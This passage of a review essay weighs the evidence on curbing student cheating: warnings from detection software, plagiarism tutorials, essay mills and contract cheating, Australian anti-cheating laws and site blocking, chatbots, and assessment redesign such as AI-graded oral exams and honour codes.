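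About 14% of the students whom the software had not flagged on the test cheated in the exam. Humbert and Lambin's preliminary estimates suggest that having cheated on the test raised the probability of cheating in the exam by 25 to 30%, but that a personal warning more than cancelled this increase, leaving warned students 3 to 5% below the unflagged group. Humbert and Lambin do not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, which would differ greatly with a baseline of 14%. The direction of the effect agrees with Dench and Joyce, and this time random assignment rules out the explanation that the warned students were about to reform anyway.

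Such a warning also suits uncertain evidence. Humbert and Lambin considered their similarity analysis too weak to justify punishing anyone. A student the software flagged by mistake got an unpleasant email, a much smaller harm than a failed course. Humbert and Lambin do not know how long the effect lasts, or whether students would keep believing repeated warnings if no penalty ever followed.

In Becker's terms, a personal warning changes the student's estimate of the chance of getting caught. Few of the cheaters in the Auburn survey had ever been caught, and several years of getting away with cheating easily outweigh a notice in a syllabus.

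### Teaching students what counts as plagiarism

Three of Youmans's four offenders said they did not know the rules. Such students may need teaching more than threats. Dee and Jacob ran the most careful experiment on whether teaching works.

Dee and Jacob recruited 28 social science and humanities courses at a highly selective American college in autumn 2007. The courses had 573 students, who wrote 1,256 papers. Students submitted their work through the courses' websites and did not know they were in an experiment. Dee and Jacob paired similar courses, matching them by professor where possible and otherwise by department or division, and then randomly chose one course from each pair.

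Students in the chosen courses could not upload a paper until they had worked through a short online tutorial. Its 18 screens defined the types of plagiarism, showed source passages beside correct and incorrect uses of them, and gave practical advice such as taking careful notes and not leaving the work until the last minute. A nine-question quiz followed, with an explanation after every answer. Over 97% of students finished it.

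To measure plagiarism, Dee and Jacob ran every paper through Turnitin and then had several people read the reports. The readers were necessary because the similarity scores often raised false alarms. Only about half of the papers with scores of 15% or more contained clear plagiarism, compared with about a third of those scoring between 11% and 15% and 16% of those scoring from 8% to 10%. Dee and Jacob counted a paper as plagiarised if it scored at least 11% and the readers agreed that it contained copied material. Nearly all of the plagiarism was what they call mosaic plagiarism, meaning copied sentences and phrases scattered through the student's own writing.

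By that measure, 3.3% of papers in the comparison courses contained plagiarism, and the tutorial cut the rate by roughly two percentage points, or about two-thirds. The comparison course had the higher rate in 11 of the 14 pairs. In two of the remaining three, neither course had any plagiarism.

With a base rate that low, the result depends on the roughly 30 papers in the entire experiment that counted as plagiarised. Comparing the raw averages of the two groups of courses gives a gap that chance would produce about 15% of the time. Comparing each course with its own partner, which suits how Dee and Jacob assigned the tutorial, lowers this to 2.5%. Two checks designed for small numbers of courses gave about 1% and 9%. Among pairs that shared a professor, where the match should be closest, the estimated effect was only half as large and could easily have been zero, although that comparison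 used just 438 papers. The tutorial probably reduced plagiarism, but the "two-thirds" figure is rough.

The college's students also had unusually high scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, averaging 1407 when the national average was 1017. Plagiarism was concentrated among those with the lowest scores, and so was the benefit of the tutorial, which reduced plagiarism by about ten percentage points among students who scored below 1200. Dee and Jacob infer that the tutorial might help even more at a typical college, where they predict a plagiarism rate of 17.7% for a student with an average score. However, students below 1200 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and the prediction extends the trend to colleges that the researchers did not study.

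Dee and Jacob surveyed the students a month after the semester ended to find out why the tutorial had worked. Nearly everyone who had taken it answered three questions about plagiarism correctly, compared with 87% of the others. Students who had taken it were not significantly more likely to think that their instructor would notice plagiarism or report it. Dee and Jacob conclude that the tutorial worked mainly by teaching students about plagiarism. They describe students' earlier state as "rational ignorance", because learning the rules takes effort and students have little reason to bother when instructors rarely look for plagiarism and punish it lightly.

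The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment. Only 51% of students replied, and those in the comparison courses already rated their instructor's chance of noticing plagiarism at 4.0 on a five-point scale, which left limited room for the tutorial to raise that rating. With a different set of statistical controls, the tutorial did significantly increase how likely students thought they were to be caught and reported, and Dee and Jacob call their evidence on the mechanism "not definitive". Students who must complete a lesson on plagiarism before uploading their work may also infer that someone intends to check it.

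In the Croatian study, by contrast, explanation did little until the instructor added software and penalties. The two findings are compatible if the students copied for different reasons. Copied phrases scattered through a mostly original paper could easily come from poor note-taking, which a tutorial can fix. Students who copy a fifth of an essay from an article their instructor has just handed them probably have less to learn about what is allowed.

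### What a fall in matches can mean

Most of these researchers measured cheating with the same kind of software whose deterrent effect they were studying. This is a problem because fewer matches don't necessarily mean less cheating. A student who fears the software may write the essay honestly, but may also avoid matches by rewording the copied passages or getting someone else to write the essay.

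After a warning about detection software, the number of flagged essays can fall much further than the number of students who cheat. Suppose that in a hypothetical class of 100, 30 students paste in copied text, and the software catches 80% of pasted essays, 10% of reworded ones and no bought ones. It flags 24 essays. The lecturer then announces that the software is in use. Of the 30 students, ten start writing honestly, ten reword the copied text, five buy essays and five keep pasting. The software now flags about five essays, a fall of 79%, but the number of students cheating has fallen by only a third, from 30 to 20.

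Stapleton worried that students in his aware class could use trial submissions to find out which phrases to reword. Near copies, in which a student has replaced some of the words, were less common in that class, which is some evidence that its students did not switch to light rewording. But he set Turnitin to ignore matches shorter than six words, so the work of a student who changed every fifth word would not have appeared in any of his categories. Walker acknowledges that Turnitin may not catch essays from ghost-writing companies, so his rates could understate the problem in every year.

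Turnitin's own figures are the most vulnerable to this difficulty. Stapleton quotes the company's claim that regular use of its service reduces unoriginal content in students' writing by 45% after six years. Plagiarism Today's *New Turnitin Study on the Impact of Plagiarism Detection in Higher Education* describes a later analysis, which counted papers in which more than half of the text matched a stored source. In schools, these fell by an average of 33.4% over five years, with declines in 43 of the 50 US states. Turnitin then applied the same measure to 1,003 colleges.

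These analyses cover far more papers than any academic study, and a fall in essays that are mostly copied is a real change in what students hand in. However, they compare customers before and after adopting the software, with no comparison group of similar institutions without it. Teachers may also check only suspicious essays at first and everything later, which would lower the share with heavy matching even if no student behaved differently. On the other hand, Turnitin can find more matches as its store grows, so the true fall in pasted text could be larger than the company reports. The analyses don't measure how many students moved to rewording or to buying essays. Turnitin also sells the product, so it has an interest in the most favourable reading.

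Dee and Jacob had people read the reports, which removes false alarms but cannot recover copying that the software missed. Their tutorial taught students to paraphrase properly, so some of the fall in measured plagiarism may reflect students who still relied heavily on a source but now put it in their own words. That is what the tutorial was meant to achieve if they cited the source, but without a citation it is still plagiarism, and Turnitin is much less likely to catch it. Dench and Joyce's identifier also missed some copying. It could recognise a classmate's file but not help from outside the course, so a student on the watch list could have stopped copying from friends and found another source.

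A better check uses a second measure that students do not know about. Humbert and Lambin compared students' code, but they also gave each student in the final exam a slightly different version of certain questions. Anyone who copied a classmate's answer was likely to submit an answer to the classmate's version. The college had never used such questions before, and the researchers kept them out of the practice tests so that students could not learn to avoid them. Warned students still cheated less when this measure was included, though some cheats had adopted more sophisticated methods. Neither measure would have identified a student who paid an outsider to take the exam, because the outsider would have answered the student's own version of each question and had no reason to share code with anyone in the class.

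## What happened when students bought original essays instead?

An essay written to order has no earlier copy for text-matching software to find. Even software that had stored every existing document would match only the essay's quotations, references and some stock phrases. Paraphrased or translated text still has a source that better software might recognise.

### What essay mills sell

Clarke and Lancaster, who coined the term "contract cheating" in 2006, found students doing it on RentACoder, a site where buyers described a job, such as writing computer code, and sellers bid to do it. Most of the misuse they identified seemed to come from computing students, according to Medway, Roper and Gillooly's *Contract cheating in UK higher education* (2018). Because the requests were public, lecturers could search them for their own assignments. But the five essay mills that Medway and colleagues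 studied dealt with customers by private chat, and four of them promised confidentiality.

The three researchers posed as Ryan, a fictional 21-year-old management student who needed a 2,000-word essay on branding, and approached five essay mills from the first page of Google's results. The mills charged more for longer essays, higher grades, more advanced degrees and shorter deadlines. All five described their work as free of plagiarism, and one offered £5,000 if an essay turned out to be plagiarised. When Ryan asked about Turnitin, two told him he could simply hand the essay in. The other three said that passing the work off as his own would be unethical, but they were still willing to sell it.

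The researchers then placed three orders. In Britain, a mark of 60 to 69 earns an upper second (2:1) and 70 or more earns a first.

| Grade ordered | Price | Delivery | Similarity score | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper second | £250 | Two days early | 24% | 60.3 |
| First | £170 | Never | | |
| First | £370.50 | Nine days early | 14% | 59.5 |

Ten academics who taught the subject marked both essays without knowing where they came from. None failed either essay, but their marks varied widely, from 40 to 75 for one and from 50 to 85 for the other. Only three of the ten preferred the essay that cost £120 more. No single source matched more than 3% of one essay or 2% of the other, so a marker who opened the Turnitin report would have seen scattered fragments. Neither Turnitin score would have raised immediate concern at the researchers' own universities, though two essays on one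 topic are too few to show how often such work passes.

Buying an essay also carried risks besides detection. Medway and colleagues recovered their £170 through a credit card claim, but they point out that shame may keep a real customer from complaining. A student who pays for a first and gets a middling second has little recourse, whatever the website guaranteed.

### How many students buy work

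Estimates of how many students outsource their work range from 1% to more than 15%. *Meaningful crime prevention or just an 'Act'* (Groves and Nagy, 2022) cites surveys that found 1% in 2006 and 7.9% in 2012. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) cites Newton's 2018 review of self-report studies, which found a rate of about 15.7% in studies published since 2014.

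Estimates vary largely because surveys count different things. SBS's *Crackdown on university cheats* cites an Australian survey in which about 6% of students admitted contract cheating, but the definition ranged from sharing notes to paying for an essay. Groves and Nagy note that students get work from friends, relatives and other students more often than from a business, usually without paying. Only the paid work is evidence of the size of the essay-mill trade. Surveys also differ in whether they cover the past year or a whole degree, and in which students reply.

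Students may not admit to buying work even in an anonymous survey. Curtis and colleagues (2022) gave Australian students an incentive to answer truthfully and estimated that about 8% had submitted bought work, well above the share who admitted it. The true rate of paid contract cheating is therefore probably higher than the lowest survey figures. But Newton's 15.7% is a poor guide to the rate at any one university because it pools studies from many countries.

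The share of essays that are bought is much smaller than the share of students who buy them. If 8% of students each bought one of the thirty or so essays in a degree, fewer than three essays in a thousand would be bought.

### Did text matching push students to essay mills?

Groves and Nagy cite Australian data in which the share of students admitting contract cheating fell from 3.5% to 2.8% over the ten years to 2014. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith report that text-matching tools came into widespread use in the same period and that copy-and-paste plagiarism fell dramatically. At least in these data, the students who stopped copying did not turn to essay mills in large numbers. Rigby and colleagues asserted that scanning software had driven cheats to buy essays, but if that were the main cause of the trade's growth, buying should have risen as universities adopted the software.

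The same figures cast doubt on the rival explanation, that more students bought essays because the internet made it easier. Websites selling essays became easier to find during those ten years, but admitted contract cheating didn't rise. However, the fall was small and the figures depend on students' honesty, so either cause could still have produced a modest increase.

Newton's higher figure for surveys since 2014 suggests that buying grew later. By then many universities had been using text matching for a decade, so easier supply is a more natural explanation for a late rise than text matching. But the earlier and later surveys asked different students different questions, which may account for some of the apparent growth.

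Original essays seem to have become easier to buy but not cheaper, at least from the sellers a student would find first. American consumer prices rose roughly sixfold between 1971 and 2018, so Termpapers Unlimited's price for custom work would be about $22 a page in 2018 money. The cheaper of the two essays that Medway and colleagues received cost £250 for 2,000 words, or about £31 for a 250-word page. Other sellers may well have charged less. The internet clearly made it easier to find a writer, which a student in 1971 could do only if someone advertised near his campus or by post.

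The evidence is stronger that text matching changed which essays students bought. In 1971 a stock essay cost little more than half as much as a custom one, and a lecturer was unlikely to have seen it before. Once universities kept every submission in a shared store, the second student to buy a stock essay ran a serious risk that it would match the first student's submission. The mills' advertising fits this. All five sites in Medway and colleagues' study promised originality, some supplied a plagiarism report with the essay, and one promised never to reuse or resell an order. Sellers would hardly stress originality unless their customers were worried about matching software. This does not show that those customers would otherwise have copied from the web, because someone who had always intended to buy an essay would also want one that passed the check.

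To tell whether text matching pushed students from copying to buying or the internet simply made essays easier to buy, researchers would need to ask the same questions of students at universities that adopted the software at different times. A rise in buying after each university's own adoption date would point to the software, while a rise everywhere at once would point to the internet. Without such a study, we don't know how many students started buying essays because of text matching.

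### Can markers recognise a bought essay?

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith cite a survey by Harper and colleagues in which two-thirds of 916 academic staff had suspected contract cheating at least once, and slightly under 40% had suspected it five times or more. Nobody checked whether these suspicions were right, or how many bought essays the same staff had passed.

Researchers can test whether markers notice bought essays by buying some themselves and mixing them with real ones. Lines (2016) gave markers 26 history essays bought from contract cheating websites, without mentioning contract cheating. The markers did not suspect it and passed most of the essays. In Turnitin, 23 of the 26 also looked acceptable.

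Markers do much better at spotting bought essays when someone tells them to look for them. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?* (2018), Dawson and Sutherland-Smith paid seven experienced markers to read the same 20 psychology assignments, six of them bought. The markers caught 62% of the bought work and wrongly flagged 4% of the real work. The 62% is based on only 42 judgments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%.

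Deakin University's *Buyer beware* (2017) lists failing to address the question, ignoring instructions and leaving out key sections among the markers' most common reasons for suspicion. These are sensible signs, because an essay mill's writer has not attended the lectures, but many honest students write essays like that too. Medway and colleagues' markers also criticised the £250 essay for not directly answering the question, but they only marked it down as they would any other weak answer.

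Dawson and Sutherland-Smith then ran a larger study with 15 markers in marketing, biology, psychology and nutrition. A research assistant bought 48 assignments from 13 websites. Each marker judged 20 assignments, again including six bought ones, then attended a three-hour workshop and judged 20 new ones. In the workshop, the markers debated four of the assignments that had caused the most mistakes, learned which were bought, and listed warning signs for their own course.

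| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Bought work caught | 58% | 82% |
| Real work wrongly flagged | 17% | 13% |
| Precision | 59% | 73% |

The rise in detection was statistically significant, but the small fall in false alarms was not. No comparison group judged a second batch without a workshop, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from an easier set of essays. The false-positive rate before training was significantly higher than the pilot's 4%, which suggests that the seven psychology markers were unusually cautious or that psychology essays were easier to judge. The researchers treated all the students' own submissions as honest work. If a few had also come from essay mills, the markers were slightly more accurate than the table shows.

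Precision is the bigger difficulty. In both studies, 30% of the assignments were bought, because the researchers needed enough of them to measure detection with the markers available. The base rate at a real university would be far lower. Applying the same error rates to other base rates gives the following precision.

| Share of essays that are bought | Pilot markers | Larger study, before training | Larger study, after training |
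|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as in the studies | 87% | 59% | 73% |
| 3% | 32% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.3% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

If three in every thousand essays were bought, trained markers would flag about 130 honest students to catch two or three cheats. Markers who knew how rare bought essays were would probably flag fewer honest students and fewer cheats. Either way, a university cannot treat a marker's suspicion as a finding of misconduct. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe it as a first step in identifying contract cheating.

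The second step is harder than it is for copying, because a panel has no source to compare with the essay. It needs other evidence that the student did not write it, such as a lack of drafts or an inability to explain the argument. Such an investigation takes hours, and if few students buy essays, the panel would spend most of those hours on students who had done nothing wrong.

### Comparing an essay with the student's earlier work

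Comparing the essay with the student's earlier work can provide more evidence. A sudden change in style may mean that somebody else wrote the essay. Turnitin built Authorship Investigate to automate this comparison, and Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2019) tested an early version in *Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?*

Twenty-four experienced markers received bundles of 20 assignments, six of which were bought. The markers first decided unaided which were bought. They then read the software's report on each assignment and could change their minds. Detection rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant change in false positives.

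Even with the software's help, these markers missed about four in ten bought essays. The gain was smaller than the one that followed the workshop, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different markers and essays. A second look may itself help a little, and no group of markers took one without the report. A finished version of the tool might do better than this early one.

Some of the weaknesses, however, are inherent in the method. A new student has no earlier work to compare. A student who has bought every essay from the same writer will have a consistent style, and the software would treat the one essay he wrote himself as inconsistent with the rest. Students' writing also changes for good reasons, including the teaching they receive.

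### Outlawing the sellers

If universities cannot reliably recognise bought essays, governments can try to make them harder to buy. In 2011, New Zealand made it an offence to provide or advertise cheating services, with fines of up to NZ$10,000 for sellers and none for students. Ireland gave its higher-education regulator the power to prosecute sellers in 2019. Seventeen American states also had some form of law by the time Groves and Nagy wrote, and England followed in April 2022 with the Skills and Post-16 Education Act.

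Australia's law, passed in September 2020, is among the toughest. Selling or advertising a cheating service carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to A$110,000, according to the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), which regulates Australian universities. Under the law's strict-liability clause, prosecutors don't have to prove what the seller intended. Proof of intent had been an obstacle in New Zealand and had delayed legislation in Britain. TEQSA can also ask a court to make internet providers block a seller's website.

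Governments have rarely used these laws against sellers. Ireland had brought no prosecutions by 2020, although its law was then only a year old. Groves and Nagy quote Draper and Newton's earlier judgement that such laws "have not been very effective". In Australia, the first finding that anyone had broken the 2020 law came in March 2026, according to TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*.

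Chegg is an American company whose subscribers could post questions and get answers from experts engaged by its Indian subsidiary. Chegg admitted that on three occasions between November 2021 and May 2022, these experts answered assessments set by Monash University in Melbourne. One was an electronic exam, which an expert answered on the day the student sat it. In *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc*, Justice Lenehan (2026) accepted the two sides' agreed penalty of A$500,000, plus A$150,000 in costs. The agency had originally alleged five contraventions.

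Chegg already had rules against this kind of use. It trained its experts to look for words such as "exam", "test" and "quiz", told them not to help with academic dishonesty, and reminded subscribers of an honour code whenever they posted a question. The experts answered the Monash questions anyway. Monash caught two of the students through its own investigation, one of whom had handed in work with the same errors as Chegg's answer. In the programming case, Lenehan assumed that the student who used the answer was not the subscriber who had posted the question. Chegg published its answers to all subscribers, so one person's request could help others cheat.

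More than four years passed between the first of these incidents and the penalty, even though Chegg is a listed company with a known address and lawyers who respond to letters. An essay mill run anonymously from abroad is much harder to pursue, and its owner has less reason to worry about an Australian court.

Groves and Nagy object that the law does nothing about why students want to cheat. They argue that it may move cheating to channels it doesn't cover, and that it exposes students' friends and relatives to heavy civil penalties for unpaid help. The education minister at the time said the law was meant to deter cheating assistance, not to prosecute friends and family, but Groves and Nagy consider its protection for them inadequate. They analyse parliamentary debates and do not test whether the law reduced cheating.

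### Blocking the sellers' websites

TEQSA has relied much more on blocking websites than on prosecution. It first went to the Federal Court, which ordered blocks on two sites, as Education Career's *TEQSA set on pro cheaters* reports. It then agreed on a faster procedure with internet providers, and the number of blocked sites rose quickly.

| Date | Sites blocked so far |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | 42 |
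| October 2022 | 152 |
| April 2024 | almost 290 |
| Mid-2025 | 475 |

The last figure, which is the latest official total, comes from TEQSA's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), which also reports 1,020 advertisements removed from social media. Academic Jobs' *TEQSA Warns Australian Universities of Aggressive Cheating Services and Blackmail Tactics* mentions more than 80 further blocks in November 2025 but gives no source.

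The number of blocked sites is a poor measure of progress because a few sites had most of the visitors. TEQSA had identified about 2,330 suspected cheating sites by October 2022, of which 580 targeted students in Australia. By March 2023 it had blocked a little over 150, which had accounted for about 70% of Australian traffic to cheating sites, according to slides from INQAAHE (2023), an international network of quality-assurance agencies. The next 300 or so blocks could affect only the remaining 30% and traffic to any new sites, so tripling the number of blocked sites can't have come close to tripling the effect.

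Traffic is a more relevant measure. TEQSA counted about 450,000 visits a month from Australia to the first 40 sites blocked in August 2022, before the block. *Govt blocks websites*, an item in a local newspaper, reports the government's claim that Australian traffic to cheating sites between September and November 2022 was half what it had been a year earlier. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that period, so students had not yet switched to chatbots. Blocking may well have caused much of the fall, but the return to campus could also have reduced demand. Many Australian universities were teaching and examining online in 2021 because of the pandemic, and students had largely returned by late 2022.

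Education Career reports an earlier claim by a minister that searches for cheating services had fallen by almost a quarter. The courts had blocked only two sites at the time, so if the law caused the fall, it did so through publicity or fear rather than blocking.

Students who try to open a blocked site now land on a TEQSA page that warns them about cheating services. That page had more than 49,000 visits in 2024–25, or about 4,000 a month. This is under 1% of the traffic the first 40 sites alone used to get. Most former visitors have evidently stopped trying the old addresses. The figures do not show whether they now write their own essays or reach the sellers through a VPN, a new address or a messaging app.

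Counts of blocked sites, deleted advertisements and companies that stop serving a country measure enforcement, but not how many students submit someone else's work, which is what universities care about. Running the same survey in the same way before the law and several years after it would be a useful way to measure that. But chatbots have made even those results hard to interpret, because a fall in buying after 2022 could have come from students switching to a free alternative.

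Sellers have changed how they find customers. The regulator TEQSA warned in its *Sector alert* (2024) that they were promoting themselves more aggressively and more often targeting their own customers for blackmail and identity theft. TEQSA said in its *Sector alert* (2026) that it had received accounts of recruiters approaching students on campus, and of sellers threatening to expose past customers unless they signed up other students. The alerts contain reports rather than counts, so they can't show that the trade is growing. Recruiting students one at a time is slower and more conspicuous than running a website, and sellers would have little reason to do it if search engines were still bringing them customers.

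Blackmail also makes buying an essay riskier, which could put off students who understand the danger. TEQSA now wants universities to explain it to students when they arrive. Nobody has yet reported whether the warning reduces buying, but unlike a warning about detection, it remains true even if the university never catches anyone.

### The trade after ChatGPT

Chatbots offered what essay mills mainly sold, original essays, at almost no cost. In 2018 Ryan paid £250 and waited up to three weeks for an essay that earned a 2:1. A student can now get 2,000 words on branding from a chatbot in a minute, and some of the students in Stephenson and Armstrong's poll had put chatbot text straight into assessed work.

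Among companies that sell academic help to students, Chegg has most clearly lost business to AI. In May 2023 it told investors that it was losing new customers to ChatGPT, and its shares fell by nearly half in a day. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut 45% of its staff, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google. Chegg answered homework questions, which is close to what a chatbot does best, so firms that write dissertations or sit exams may have lost less business. Most of those firms are private, and many are illegal, so they have no public accounts to check.

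TEQSA's 2026 alert shows that firms that sell essays still exist three years after ChatGPT's release. Some students may use them because they distrust a chatbot's work, worry about AI detectors or want someone else to take the whole course for them. Academic Jobs, a weak source, claims that the sellers now use AI themselves. If so, some customers are paying someone to use a chatbot for them, and the sellers' costs have fallen along with their competitors' prices.

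Chatbots help students less in supervised exams, so part of the cheating trade has moved there to meet the demand. SBS News' *A tiny camera. A hidden earpiece* (2026) reports that exam cheating in Australia is becoming harder to detect and more lucrative for equipment sellers. The student wears a concealed camera and earpiece, and an accomplice outside the room supplies the answers.

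## Did changing assessments and incentives reduce cheating?

Lecturers can change an assignment so that bought or copied work earns less or is harder to hand in. Universities call this assessment redesign, a term they use for at least four different changes: making tasks more realistic, supervising students or questioning them about their work, building a culture of honesty, and easing pressure on students. Each affects a different part of the decision to cheat, so evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do. Researchers have tested warnings about detection in randomised trials, but the evidence on these four changes comes mostly from surveys.

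### More realistic tasks

Educators call a task "authentic" if it resembles what graduates do outside university. For example, a student might draft a marketing plan for a local firm instead of writing an essay on branding. Advocates hope that students will find such work worth doing. Essay mills also can't resell an old essay for such a task, but a writer who will produce a custom essay for £250 will probably write a custom marketing plan too.

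In *Does authentic assessment assure academic integrity?*, Ellis, van Haeringen and colleagues (2019) collected 221 orders from custom-writing websites and 198 assessment tasks in which someone had detected contract cheating. They checked each task for five features of authentic assessment, including complexity, real-world impact and fidelity. Students had routinely outsourced tasks with none of these features, tasks with some and tasks with all five.

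So realism does not prevent outsourcing, but it might still reduce it. Ellis and colleagues counted the tasks that students outsourced, but not all the tasks that lecturers set. Suppose that 10% of a university's tasks had all five features, but only 5% of its outsourced tasks did. Students would then be about half as likely to outsource a fully realistic task as any other, even though the researchers would still have found realistic tasks among those outsourced.

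Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2019) compared types of task more directly in *Contract cheating and assessment design*. They surveyed 14,086 students and 1,147 educators at eight Australian universities. They asked students how likely contract cheating was for each type of task, and asked educators which types they set. The publisher's summary, *Educators need more resources to tackle contract cheating in universities*, gives some of the students' answers.

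| Type of task | Students who thought contract cheating likely |
|---|---|
| Heavily weighted, or due at short notice | About a third |
| Requires research, analysis and thinking skills | 19% |
| Has no right or wrong answer | 15% |
| Integrates knowledge and skills | 14% |
| Develops relevant professional skills | 10% |

Students thought cheating was less likely on tasks that developed professional skills than on research tasks, which gives some support to making assessments realistic. But the percentages measure students' beliefs about cheating, not how often it happened. Students who have never considered buying an essay can still guess which essays other people buy, and they may share a mistaken stereotype. Students who admitted cheating thought it was more likely than other students did, for every type of task.

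Students thought cheating was least likely in four types of assessment: oral explanations of written work, tasks done in class, personalised tasks, and reflections on a work placement. Educators set these least often, though those who reported more support from their university were more likely to use them. This suggests that educators know about these assessments but lack the time or staff to run them.

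The students answered several years before ChatGPT was released. A chatbot can now write a convincing reflection on a hospital placement from a few details, and can tailor almost any assignment to a student's circumstances. Oral explanations and in-class tasks have probably lost less of their effectiveness against cheating, because the student has to be present.

### Supervised exams

Exams stop students from handing in someone else's essay, but students can still get help in other ways. Rowena Harper, Tracey Bretag and Kiata Rundle used the Australian survey to compare the cheating that students admitted with what staff had detected. According to Times Higher Education's *Cheats 'exploiting false sense of security' in exams* (2020), seven of the ten types of contract cheating that students most often reported involved help in exams, especially multiple-choice and short-answer ones, while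 all ten types that staff most often detected involved assignments. Students reported cheating in multiple-choice tests at more than twice the rate at which staff reported catching it.

Copying in these tests takes little skill. Campus Morning Mail's *Student cheating that gets missed* quotes the researchers' point that a student can glance at the boxes a neighbour has ticked or whisper a question number to a friend. Harper also told Times Higher Education about dental students who smuggled fake teeth into practical exams.

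These results don't show that essays are safer than exams. A student who copies one multiple-choice answer gains far less than one who buys a whole essay, but each counts as a case of cheating. The rates for staff and students are also hard to compare, because a lecturer may mark hundreds of students' work while each student answered only for themselves. Since the survey, chatbots have made unsupervised essays much easier to fake, while closely supervised exams have changed much less. Still, the study gives universities good reason not to assume that having an invigilator makes an exam secure.

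Supervising an exam is partly a form of detection, since a student whose earpiece goes unnoticed keeps the grade. But invigilators have an easier job than people marking take-home essays, because an earpiece or a hidden phone is much clearer evidence of cheating than a suspicious change in style.

Exams provide this security but measure a narrower range of skills. A student who can spend three weeks researching a question and revising an argument may do badly when writing from memory for two hours, and an employer can't learn about the first skill from the exam mark. In TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), a group of Australian assessment experts warn that universities may fall back on timed exams because they are familiar and easy. They think this could worsen existing inequities and make assessment less useful for learning, but they do not estimate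 the size of either effect.

### Oral exams and what they cost

An oral exam makes it less important to find out who wrote an essay. A student who can't explain the essay gets few marks, and one who bought it but studied it well enough to defend it under questioning has at least learned the material.

Whether oral assessment reduces cheating depends on the examiner asking follow-up questions. Bretag told Times Higher Education that someone else can do the research, write the notes and make the slides for an oral presentation. When a student then presents stiffly, she said, lecturers often assume that the student is a poor speaker and are lenient, when in fact the student doesn't know the work.

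Oral exams have become more common since ChatGPT's release. Gecker (2026) reports that a growing number of American professors use them, including one at Cornell whose biomedical engineering students must defend their work aloud without a laptop, pen or paper. VnExpress' *AI rise in classroom pushes professors back to old-style oral exams* mentions oral exams in a business class of 600 students at Western University in Canada and in six large engineering courses at the University of California, San Diego. These reports show that large courses can hold oral exams, but they give no figures on whether cheating fell.

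Staff time is the main obstacle to oral exams. Evisions, a company newsletter and so a weak source, describes a study in which oral exams required one "instructional resource" for every 24 students and ended when the study's US National Science Foundation grant ran out. At that ratio, a course of 600 would need 25. But Bruff suggests in *Implementing Oral Exams for Learning and Assessment*, in the University of Virginia's guide for teachers, that oral exams may even save grading time. That is plausible if a short conversation replaces a long essay, but much less so if students do both.

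Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, tried to cut the cost of oral exams by having AI conduct and grade them. Students on their course at New York University had been handing in polished project reports, but many could not explain a single decision from their own work when questioned in class. The researchers built a voice system and used it for the final exam with 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

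The exam had three parts. The system checked the student's identity, asked about the student's project using details the researchers had supplied, and then discussed one of the cases from the course. Three language models from different companies then each scored the transcript on five criteria. Each model read the other two's scores and reasons and could revise its own, and one of the three wrote the final grade.

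| Method | Approximate cost per student |
|---|---|
| AI exam, grading only | $0.29 in 2025, $0.96 in 2026 |
| AI exam of 30 minutes, with voice at full price | $3.40 |
| Two human examiners for 30 minutes, at $25 an hour each | $25 |

The first row excludes a $99 monthly subscription that covered all the speaking time, which adds just under $3 a student if each cohort used one month. None of the rows includes the four to eight hours it took to write a new exam. The cost of human examiners depends heavily on their hourly rate, and would be $100 a student at $100 an hour.

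The quality of the grades is less clear. In the first cohort, the three models gave identical scores on only 29% of the criteria before they read one another's reasons, and on 74% afterwards. Graders who have seen each other's marks usually move closer together whether or not the marks are right, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they cannot rule out this explanation. One model was consistently more lenient than the other two, and discussion reduced this difference but did not remove it.

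The exam's security is also uncertain. Students could take it at any time during a nine-day window, and they recorded themselves by webcam to discourage outside help. The University of Sydney (2025) has shown its staff that AI can already transcribe an online oral exam and help the student answer. A student at New York University might therefore have used one AI system to answer another. Supervising students in person would make this much harder, but would add back some of the cost that the system saves.

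Ipeirotis and Rizakos call their work a field report, not a controlled study. They did not measure whether the oral exam reduced cheating on the written projects. Oral exams can also disadvantage honest students, such as those who stammer or who write English much better than they speak it. Any comparison with written exams should check these students' results separately.

### Honour codes

An honour code is meant to change what students think of cheating. Under a traditional American code, students sign a pledge, sit their exams without an invigilator and help judge classmates accused of cheating. Many codes also require students to report cheating they see.

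Donald McCabe of Rutgers University spent decades surveying students at American colleges about their own cheating. Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* contains results from his 1999 survey, and Duke University (2006) published some results from 2005. The figures below are the shares of students who admitted to each behavior at least once.

| Behaviour | 1999, no code | 1999, code | 2005, no code | 2005, code |
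|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a few sentences without a footnote | 45% | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Working together when told to work alone | 48% | 39% | 40% | 24% |
| Getting questions or answers from someone who had already taken the test | 53% | 33% | 21% | 8% |
| Falsifying laboratory data | 22% | 28% | 21% | 11% |

The 2005 question about copying covered only electronic sources, and the 1999 question about laboratory data also covered other research data. Students at colleges with codes admitted less cheating in every comparison except falsified data in 1999. The gap was widest for tests. In 1999, 20% of students at colleges without a code and 8% at colleges with one admitted copying in a test with the other person's knowledge.

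But the two groups of colleges attract different students. Students who dislike cheating may choose a college because it has an honour code, and those who expect to cheat may avoid colleges that have one. Colleges with codes may also differ in size, wealth or selectivity. And a student who has signed a pledge may be less willing to admit breaking it, even in an anonymous survey. All of these could make honour codes look more effective than they are.

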